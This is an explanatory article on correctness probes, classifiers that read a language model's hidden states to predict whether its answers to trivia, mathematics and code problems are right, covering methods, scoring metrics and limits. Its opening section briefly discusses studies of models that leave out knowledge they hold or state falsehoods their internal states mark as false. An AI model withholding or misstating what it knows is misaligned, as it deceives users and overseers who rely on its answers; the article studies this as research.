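# Internal probes that predict whether a language model's own solution is correct

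## What a correctness probe is and how it is tested

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, they compute long lists of numbers called hidden states, which determine the next token. To make a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many answers already marked right or wrong, then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups, without changing the language model.

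Besides catching mistakes, researchers hope to use probes on questions whose answers people cannot check. If a model has knowledge that it leaves out of its answers, a probe trained on checkable questions might recover it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found questions on which a model mostly gave a wrong answer while a probe on its hidden states picked out the right one. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had already suggested a mundane cause. A model writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which is false. Researchers still dispute how often models leave out knowledge in this way and how much of it a probe can recover.

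### Origins

Probing is older than today's language models. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) for a tool that shows what each layer of a neural network contributes. Most early work on language looked for properties a linguist could annotate, such as tense or part of speech.

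In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied two estimates of a model's own success. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer is right. P(IK), for "I know", is predicted from the question alone, before the model answers. To train the P(IK) classifier, they sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. Because they trained the whole model along with the new classifier, P(IK) is a precursor of the correctness probe and not quite an example of one. They note in a footnote that the classifier might learn only how hard a question is in general, and nothing about what this particular model knows, a concern that has persisted.

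Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a language model's hidden states reveal if a statement is true, without changing the model itself. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics (one false example is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34") and recorded the hidden states as a model read each one. They then trained a small neural network on five topics to classify sentences from the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for another. Asking the first model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was little better than chance. Most of the sentences came from the researchers rather than the model, so the result concerns how a model represents what it reads and does not show whether the same holds for answers it produces.

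### Building a probe

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector for each token, updates it with information from earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called hidden states, and each is identified by its layer and its token. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, so a 200-token answer produces 8,000 hidden states. A probe usually reads one of them. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell only text output do not give.

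Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, followed a typical recipe. They gave Qwen3-14B about 10,000 trivia questions and let it reason and answer. A second language model compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. For each answer the researchers stored a single hidden state, from layer 24, at the last token before the answer begins. Then they fitted a logistic regression:

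p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (1, 0.5), weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p = 0.73. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The penalty is −log p for each right answer and −log(1 − p) for each wrong one. A further penalty keeps the weights small, because 5,120 free weights can otherwise fit a lot of noise in 10,000 examples.

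An even simpler probe needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of all right answers, average those of all wrong answers, and subtract:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The score of a new hidden state is its position along this difference-of-means direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used this method and got robust results from as few as 160 examples; 2,560 examples did as well as the full set of 48,540. Logistic regression can find a different direction from the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why, for probes that separate true statements from false ones. Suppose the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for some unrelated feature. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference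 from that feature, which helps it classify but means the weights no longer point along truth.

Both probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself, and its success would then reflect the classifier rather than the model. Belinkov describes a check in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can reproduce only by memorising them. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones tended to be smaller for non-linear probes than for linear ones, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' accuracy comes from memorising. Some researchers do allow non-linear probes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, allowed their probes a hidden layer, though many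 of the best ones did not need it.

How well a probe predicts correctness depends on which layer it reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers predict poorly and that the best layer usually lies between the middle of the stack and the end. Xi and colleagues found the most stable signal at roughly 60–65% of the depth, with layers near the output doing worse on new kinds of question. Azaria and Mitchell had expected this, reasoning that the last layers are devoted to generating the next token. Xi and colleagues compared 1,760 configurations for one model. The best of that many will score well partly by luck, so they chose the configuration on one set of questions and reported results on others.

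All answers to the same question must be kept together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can identify the question and base its prediction on whether the other answers to it were correct. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that a leak of this general type inflated the author's own earlier results. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same rule to the hidden states of a single chain of reasoning, which closely resemble one another.

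The correctness labels also need checking. When Kirin gave a model 224 tokens to solve school mathematics problems, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong in the first batch had hit the token limit before the solution was finished, so a probe trained on those labels would partly be predicting length.

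### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is a poor measure of a correctness probe. If a model is right 95% of the time, a probe that always predicts success is 95% accurate without using any information from the model's internal state. Most studies instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

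If a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83, although the probe now gives its highest-scored answer a probability of only 0.45. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which requires that about 70% of the answers scored at about 0.7 are right, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the scores into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the original scores are split into two bins at 0.5,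 the lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3 and half of the answers are right, so the gap is 0.2. The other three scores average 0.73 and the share of right answers is 0.67, so the gap in the upper bin is 0.07. Weighting the gaps by two answers and three gives an ECE of 0.12.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probe's score for each solution and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and both bad ordering and bad calibration raise it.

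| Scores given to the five answers | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| All halved | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

As the last row shows, a paper can report good calibration for a probe that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Three of the five answers are right, so a probe that returns 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives every answer the same score.

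Researchers usually compute ECE with ten bins. Xi and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable. The Brier score depends heavily on how often the model is right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time, and the probe of Xi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.076. That is better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, but worse than the 0.062 from always predicting 6.6%. The probe's AUROC of 0.70 is a fairer measure here and indicates a modest ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

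### When the probe reads

A probe can read a hidden state at three moments, and the results mean different things.

A probe that reads the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer can only forecast whether the answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the hidden state at this point. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does the same, and its probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. In the same study, prompt length alone gave 0.657, so even a score far above 0.5 may partly reflect very simple cues. If a model answers the same question twice, once rightly and once wrongly, the probe gives the same score both times because the hidden state before the answer is identical.

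Reading the model's state during its reasoning suits models that write long chains of thought before they answer. Zhang and colleagues split these chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" into chunks that each end in a provisional answer, and read the state at the end of each chunk. They also read it at earlier points and found that prediction improved as the provisional answer came closer. It is hard to be sure that a reading comes before the answer. Kirin at first cut each text at the line marked as the final answer, and described the results as strictly pre-answer. A later count found that 56% of the model's usable answers to a set of logic puzzles already stated the correct conclusion above that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer rather than predicting one.

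After the answer, the hidden state can reflect both the question and what the model wrote. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for models that run on local machines, finds that this state predicts correctness better than the one before the answer. Performance also depends heavily on which token the probe reads. Orgad and colleagues located the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the last of these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85. A probe at the last token of the whole response reached 0.71, which was worse than the 0.76 from a probe at the end of the question, before the model had answered.

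### Truth, correctness and confidence

Much of the disagreement about these probes comes from confusing three properties that usually coincide: whether the model's own answer is correct, whether the model judges that answer to be correct, and whether a statement shown to the model is true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which they differ. Asked "What is 14 × 14?", the model answers 197, which is wrong because the product is 196. Yet when asked in a separate prompt whether its answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. The sentence "14 × 14 = 196", shown to the same model, is true regardless of what the model would have answered or how sure it would have been.

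A statement can be true or false without being an answer to a question. Marks and Tegmark study truth only in this sense and exclude question answering, since they consider text such as "What country is Paris in? France" to have no truth value. They use sentences supplied by researchers to look for truth directions, which are directions among the hidden states that separate true statements from false ones. Correctness is a property of an answer that the model itself produced, judged against the question. Confidence is the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct, and it can be high when the answer is wrong.

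A model's confidence can also be measured in several ways, such as by a number it states, its yes-or-no verdict on its answer, or the probabilities of the tokens it chose. These measures can disagree with each other or with a probe. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a linear accuracy probe reads is nearly at right angles to the direction associated with the model's stated confidence, so moving a hidden state along one would barely change its position along the other.

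On most questions, a capable model is both correct and confident, and its answer would be true if written out as a statement. A researcher who trains a probe on such data to detect correctness may get one that detects confidence instead, and could not tell from the AUROC. Only examples like 197, where these properties do not all agree, can help determine which one the probe detects.

### Readable and used

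A probe's success at predicting correctness does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and its success shows only a correlation between hidden states and a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step accesses. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds that the patient may not hear.

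To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change its hidden state and see whether its behaviour changes. The results are mixed. Belinkov describes one experiment in which adjusting the hidden states with a probe's help improved a model's grammar on purpose-built test sentences, and another in which erasing an easily readable property did not necessarily hurt the model much. Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states along directions found by probes to make a model treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, with directions found from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. The two kinds of probe had classified the test statements about equally well, so accuracy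 alone could not show which direction affected the model more.

There is less evidence that models use the information correctness probes detect. Kirin tried several ways of using a readable signal to improve answers, including pushing the hidden states along directions taken from probes, and none worked. Such a probe can still be useful as an error detector, because a person or another program can act on its score. Showing that a model "knows" its answer is wrong requires more evidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it, partly because stopping the reasoning whenever the probe was confident cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. This shows that something outside the model can use the information, but it doesn't establish whether the model had access to it and didn't use it, or never had it in a form it could act on.

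## Predicting correctness in mathematical reasoning

Researchers often test correctness probes on mathematics because a program can check most final answers against a known correct answer. Reasoning models also tend to reach an answer, recheck it and try another method, so one solution can contain several answers, some right and some wrong.

### Probes on intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues used these repeated attempts in six open reasoning models. Five were Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder American competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

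The researchers cut each chain of thought into chunks and gave them, with the true answer, to a separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which picked out any intermediate answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong. They merged each chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk. For the five imitation-trained models, up to 1,000 problems per question set gave roughly 4,000 to 9,000 labelled chunks for training.

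The paper reports AUROCs above 0.7 whenever the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but its table lists 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on logic puzzles. Probes did better on mathematics than on logic, and better on larger models. The probe on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored above 0.9 on AIME, but this figure is rough because the test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

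The next table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's probes performed on other question sets. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets.

| Training questions | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
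| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss. On AIME they still ranked answers fairly well, but their scores were no longer accurate as probabilities, probably because they were too high. In the training data, 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, against 35% on AIME, so a probe that learned its probabilities on MATH would overestimate the chance that an AIME answer was correct.

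The puzzle-trained probe ranked AIME answers better than puzzle answers, and about as well as a probe trained on AIME (0.80). This surprising result may be luck, since the test had only 30 AIME problems. All these figures pool answers to different problems, so a probe can score well partly by recognising which problems are hard.

Calibration on familiar questions was good, but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, while the values in the paper's table range from 0.01 to 0.14. The table also shows that a well-calibrated probe can be of little use as a filter. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.03, yet when the probe's scores were turned into yes-or-no predictions, it accepted almost all of the wrong answers along with the right ones.

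The same method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model without training in long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens a model's ability to verify its own answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the chat model's probe had less training data. It had at most 1,000 examples, because the model gave one answer per problem, while the reasoning model's probe had about 6,300. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, also not a reasoning model, by sampling five answers per question and reading many hidden states from each. A strong signal therefore doesn't seem to require long-reasoning training, though such training may help.

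Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden state at the end of each paragraph inside a chunk, before the answer appeared. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10% lower halfway, and 5% lower at the 95% mark. They conclude that the model holds information about an answer before writing it. They may be right, but accuracies in the 60s are weak evidence, because about three quarters of the answers are correct and always predicting "correct" would score higher.

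### What early exit shows

If a probe can identify a correct answer partway through a chain of thought, the model could stop there and save the remaining tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried this on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They went through each chain of thought chunk by chunk, stopped at the first answer the probe scored above a threshold, and took that answer as final.

The model got 88.6% of the problems right without early exit. A threshold of 0.9 kept that accuracy and saved 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% but lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500. At 0.8, accuracy fell to 87.4%. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers used about as many tokens as the 0.8 threshold but got only about 82.5% of the problems right.

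So the probe is useful for deciding when to stop. But early exit can preserve accuracy without any information about correctness, which weakens the paper's conclusion that models fail to use the information they encode. Suppose a model has reached a wrong answer and would still give it after another 3,000 tokens. Stopping now would not lower accuracy. A signal that the answer will not change would therefore save tokens as safely as a signal that the answer is right.

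*Prune to Probe* (2026) describes a system that makes limited, temporary changes to a model's activations to test whether its decision is stable, and stops the reasoning if it is. On MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the system shortened the reasoning without making answers wrong that would otherwise have been correct. The paper warns against using the stopping rule to verify answers, because it can preserve a wrong answer or cut off the computation that would have corrected it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probe on correctness, so it was not designed merely to detect stability. But they compared it only with stopping at a fixed point, not with a rule such as stopping when two successive answers agree.

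*ChainSearch* (2026) raises several other objections. The early-exit test allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem. MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. The probe also reads the last layer, which comes after the model has done nearly all its work on the next token. This matters for judging whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In a standard transformer, later tokens draw on the intermediate layers of earlier tokens, while the last layer's output serves only to choose the next token. The rest of the reasoning therefore never directly uses the state the probe reads, although earlier layers may well hold the same information.

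The way the models were trained may also explain the wasted tokens. The Llama model in this test had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's texts, including the double-checks, so it could keep double-checking regardless of what its hidden states contained.

Attempts to improve answers by intervening on hidden states have had mixed results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe could predict failure from the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text, with an AUROC of 0.79. Four kinds of intervention failed to improve the answers, and the paper calls the signal diagnostic, not causal. When one intervention replaced hidden states in wrong solutions with states from correct ones, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero, which may show only that the replacement was too crude. Kirin mentions another study that steered hidden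 states along the paths of reasoning and improved results on long problems.

### Cheaper substitutes for a reward model

Besides early exit, a correctness score can be used to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Developers usually do this with a reward model, a separate language model trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Either can be as large as the model it checks, and running it adds a lot of computation. A probe adds little because it reuses hidden states already computed by the model that wrote the solution.

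LiLaVe, the verifier by Piotrowski and colleagues, uses the hidden states of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 states in all. A set of decision trees scores each state, and the average score is the estimated probability that the final answer is right. The researchers compared LiLaVe with two 8-billion-parameter outcome reward models on five sets of mathematics questions. LiLaVe had a higher AUROC than one of them on four sets and than the other on two. On MATH, LiLaVe scored 0.88, and the reward models scored 0.79 and 0.90.

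Each reward model was trained on more than 250,000 examples, while LiLaVe was trained on only 5,000 per set. But LiLaVe's examples came from the model being tested, and mostly from the same kind of question, whereas the reward models were trained on solutions by other language models. A reward model trained on Llama's own answers would have been a stronger baseline.

LiLaVe's results also show how much AUROC depends on the way researchers collect the answers. Classifiers trained on GSM8K answers sampled at temperature 0 had an AUROC of 0.74 on other answers at that temperature and 0.87 on answers sampled at temperature 1.1, where the model's choice of tokens is more random. Piotrowski and colleagues think that high temperatures produce mistakes that are easier to spot. Two papers' AUROCs may therefore differ by 0.1 only because the papers collected answers differently.

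LiLaVe's scores were more useful in combination with other methods than as the only basis for choosing an answer. Picking the highest-scoring solution from up to 16 samples eventually became less accurate than a simple majority vote as the number of samples grew, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution with a high score. Weighting each vote by its LiLaVe score worked best. The scores also helped decide when to ask the model to correct itself. Asking every time lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking only when the score was low raised accuracy, significantly so on two of the four question sets, but the best threshold differed between sets.

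*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) scores individual reasoning steps instead. Its probe, a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters, takes the hidden states from all layers for every token in a step and estimates the probability that the step is correct. Another version uses attention weights and token probabilities. The training data came from about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems, with each step marked right or wrong by either DeepSeek-R1 or the model under study. Both were given the reference answer, so the method depends on problems with known answers even when the model marks its own steps, an option the paper calls self-supervised.

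Ni and colleagues measured how well the probe identified wrong steps using the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about the same as the fraction of steps that are wrong. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight question sets, guessing scored 0.28, the best process reward model 0.57, and the best probe 0.60. Reward models up to 810 times larger than the probe scored slightly higher on mathematics, 0.51 to 0.50. The probe scored higher on planning and general-knowledge questions, 0.67 to 0.60, although it was trained only on mathematics.

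Results were less consistent on models that reasoned freely instead of writing one step per line. For Qwen3-32B, the best reward model scored 0.61 overall, compared with 0.59 for the probe, and 0.93 on GSM8K, compared with 0.54. With Qwen3-1.7B, choosing among ten solutions by the probe's score gave 60.6% accuracy, the same as using the model's own token probabilities, while the best reward model gave 63.0%.

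When Ni and colleagues combined a reward model's score with a probe's, detection of wrong steps on MATH rose from 0.59 for the reward model alone to 0.61, and it also improved on the two other mathematics sets. This is possibly because the reward model adds mathematical knowledge while the probe picks up signs of difficulty in the original model. A probe is small, but it works only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on. A reward model reads text, so it can score solutions from any source, though its accuracy varies.

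The simplest of these verifiers fits no weights at all. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, compared new solutions with old ones. They took the hidden states at all layers just before the reasoning began and just after it ended, and subtracted:

Δh = h_end − h_start

The subtraction removes some of the question's effect on the hidden state and leaves Δh, the change over the course of the reasoning. The researchers averaged Δh separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong past solutions. The method predicts that a new solution is correct if its Δh is closer to the average for correct solutions than to the average for wrong ones. It ranks multiple solutions by the distance of their Δh from the average for correct solutions.

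Liang and colleagues did not compare the hidden-state method with a trained reward model; their closest comparison was with GPT-4o acting as a judge. On solutions to the 2024 AIME problems by Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the hidden-state method had an accuracy of 81% and GPT-4o 59%. For the stronger Polaris-4B, the figures were 81% and 80%, but labeling every solution correct would have been 79% accurate.

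Ranking solutions to the same problem is a stricter test, because the method cannot use differences in problem difficulty to tell them apart. The small model generated 64 solutions per problem. A vote among the 16 that the method ranked highest gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64, a difference of four problems in a 30-problem competition. Polaris solved no additional problems on the 2024 set and one more on the 2025 set.

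The method added little for two models trained by imitation. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation exposes a model to too few failures, whereas reinforcement learning separates success from failure in the model's hidden states. Yet most of the models that Zhang and colleagues successfully probed were also trained by imitation, so a probe with fitted weights may detect a signal that comparing distances misses. The later version of the paper, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), limits its claims to tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure.

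### Errors that probes miss

A wrong solution can mean that the problem is too hard for the model, that the model was unlucky, or that it made one mistake and never recovered. These cases call for different remedies, but an AUROC does not distinguish them. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separated them for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems.

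They cut each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. At about 60% of the steps they let the model continue afresh, usually 8 or 16 times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Suppose that half of the fresh attempts succeed from the bare problem, and that the success rates after each of four steps are 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0. The solution was still recoverable after step 2 and never again, so step 3 was fatal. Formally, with V_t as the success rate after step t,

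V*_t = the highest of V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T

where T is the last step. The fatal step is the first at which V*_t falls to 0.1 or below. Taking the highest later value prevents a temporary dip from counting as fatal.

If V* is already that low before any reasoning, the failure is a capability gap, meaning the model almost never solves the problem from any point in the solution. If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, the failure is a near miss, and another attempt from the last step could still succeed. The remaining wrong solutions each have a fatal step partway through.

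Subhnil and colleagues then trained a correctness probe on the final labels of 144,000 solutions per model, holding out some problems for testing. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A comparison classifier trained on eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was larger than chance would explain, but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses hidden information.

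They counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right at the final step.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong solutions, 8B model | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02, but it missed most of the incorrect solutions. This can happen because 83% of the larger model's solutions were correct, so a calibrated probe rates a solution below 50% only when there is strong evidence of an error. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct solutions.

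The cutoff does not explain why near misses are easier to catch than fatal steps. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for solution length, the position of the answer, problem difficulty and the initial chance of success. The gap was still 12 percentage points for the larger model but only 4 for the smaller, below the 8-point minimum they had set for a meaningful difference. One plausible explanation is that the probe responds to how settled the model is on its answer. At the end of a near miss, fresh continuations still sometimes give the right answer. After a fatal step they almost never do, and the model may look as settled as it does when it is right. If so, a correctness probe is weakest on the errors that most need an outside check.

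A different probe on the same hidden states, trained on success rates instead of final labels for the wrong solutions, reversed the order. Given one solution with a fatal step and one near miss, the original probe for the larger model scored the fatal-step solution higher 76% of the time, and the new one did so 40% of the time. So the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of solution, and how a probe uses it depends on training. The change in labels may not explain the whole difference, because the new probe could also use later steps when scoring earlier ones, and its training schedule and weighting of steps were different.

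### What a final-answer label can teach

Subhnil and colleagues work out what a probe learns when every step of a solution carries the label of its final answer. Suppose that 70% of all solutions that pass through a certain hidden state end correctly. If the probe gives that state a score of p, the average penalty is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. An ideal probe with unlimited data would therefore learn, for every hidden state, how often solutions in that state succeed. If the hidden state also keeps everything in the text so far that bears on success, this is exactly the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point. A plain right-or-wrong mark at the end is enough to teach this, with no need to mark the steps.

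Labeling a whole solution as right or wrong doesn't train a probe to distinguish why solutions fail. The probe should give two hidden states the same score if they have the same chance of success, even if the model can't solve the problem in one case and has just dropped a minus sign in the other. The label also doesn't identify valid steps. If step 9 ruins a solution, steps 1 to 8 are still labeled "wrong". Ni and colleagues used step labels that record whether each step is sound, but even those don't identify which steps make a solution fail, since a model can make an unsound step and recover.

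Probe scores dropped very little at fatal steps, although they should still drop suddenly there because the chance of success does. The larger model's probe scored fatal steps 0.035 lower than other steps, and only 0.005 lower than steps at a similar position in the same solution.

Whether a step was fatal depends on what happened afterwards. From a point with a 5% chance of success, one continuation may recover and another may not, but a probe that reads only the text up to that point gets the same input in both cases. However the steps are labelled, the probe can estimate the chance of recovery but can't always predict whether a particular continuation will recover.

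That limit does not apply to a probe that reads the finished solution, so Subhnil and colleagues trained one directly on the location of the fatal step. They compared it with a rule that used only the solution's length, always picking a step at a fixed fraction of the total. Fatal steps come late, typically 70% of the way through for the smaller model. In that model's solutions, the probe came within two steps of the fatal one 46.3% of the time and the rule 46.9%. The probe did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on success rates, which scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

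The hidden states may still contain the information despite these results. The labels came from small numbers of fresh attempts, often at every second step, so many fatal steps were marked in slightly the wrong place. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that this noise is the main problem. Their software also read the hidden states too early in the text. For about half of the solutions, the state it used for the final step came from an earlier step. The same error affected the correctness probe, so its AUROC of 0.81 may understate how well these models' hidden states can predict correctness.

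## Predicting correctness of generated code

A solution to a mathematics problem usually ends in an answer that a program can compare with a known one. Code has no single right text, so researchers run it on a set of test inputs and label it correct if every output is as expected. This label is objective, but narrower than what a programmer means by "correct". Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the text of a note from a folder called "notes":

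```python
def read_note(name):
    return open("notes/" + name).read()
```

A function that should return only files from a notes folder can be labeled "correct" even though it is wrong and insecure. A test might ask for "monday.txt" and compare the result with the file, and the function would pass. But ".." in a file path means the folder above, so a user who asks for "../passwords.txt" gets a file from outside the notes folder.

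Tests that run every line of a program don't rule out such faults, since the "monday.txt" test already runs every line of this one. The usual benchmarks also have few tests. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 7.8 per problem for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and 5.6 for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that mostly rely on outside software libraries. A probe trained on labels from these tests predicts whether code will pass them, even when they miss a fault.

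### Before any code exists

The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses only the model's hidden states from the prompt. The study used one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The model wrote one program for each problem, and 40% passed. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the problems into training and test sets.

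Because prompt length alone had some predictive power (0.657), the study removed its effect from the hidden states. For each of the 2,560 numbers in a hidden state, it fitted a straight line

h_j ≈ a_j + b_j × (number of tokens in the prompt)

and kept only the difference between the number and the line. A probe trained on these differences still reached 0.842. A straight line can leave curved effects of length behind, but these probably don't explain much: three kinds of nonlinear model that saw only the length did no better than 0.657.

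Other properties of the prompt could explain the result. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and the study did not check how well these labels alone predict success. The study also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be solutions that were cut short, as in Kirin's first batch of mathematics answers.

The study also tried to test whether hidden states can predict a successful repair. The model got up to four more tries at each of the 266 problems it had failed, along with the error message. It solved only 20 of them, too few to answer the question.

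### Where in a program the signal sits

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared probes applied at different points in a response. Four open models each generated ten responses to every problem in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and Klassert discarded those that contained no program. Each probe was a set of decision trees that took as input the last layer's hidden state at a single token. The table gives the probes' AUROC at the first token of the response and at the last token of the code.

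| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token | LiveCodeBench, end of code | BigCodeBench, first token | BigCodeBench, end of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
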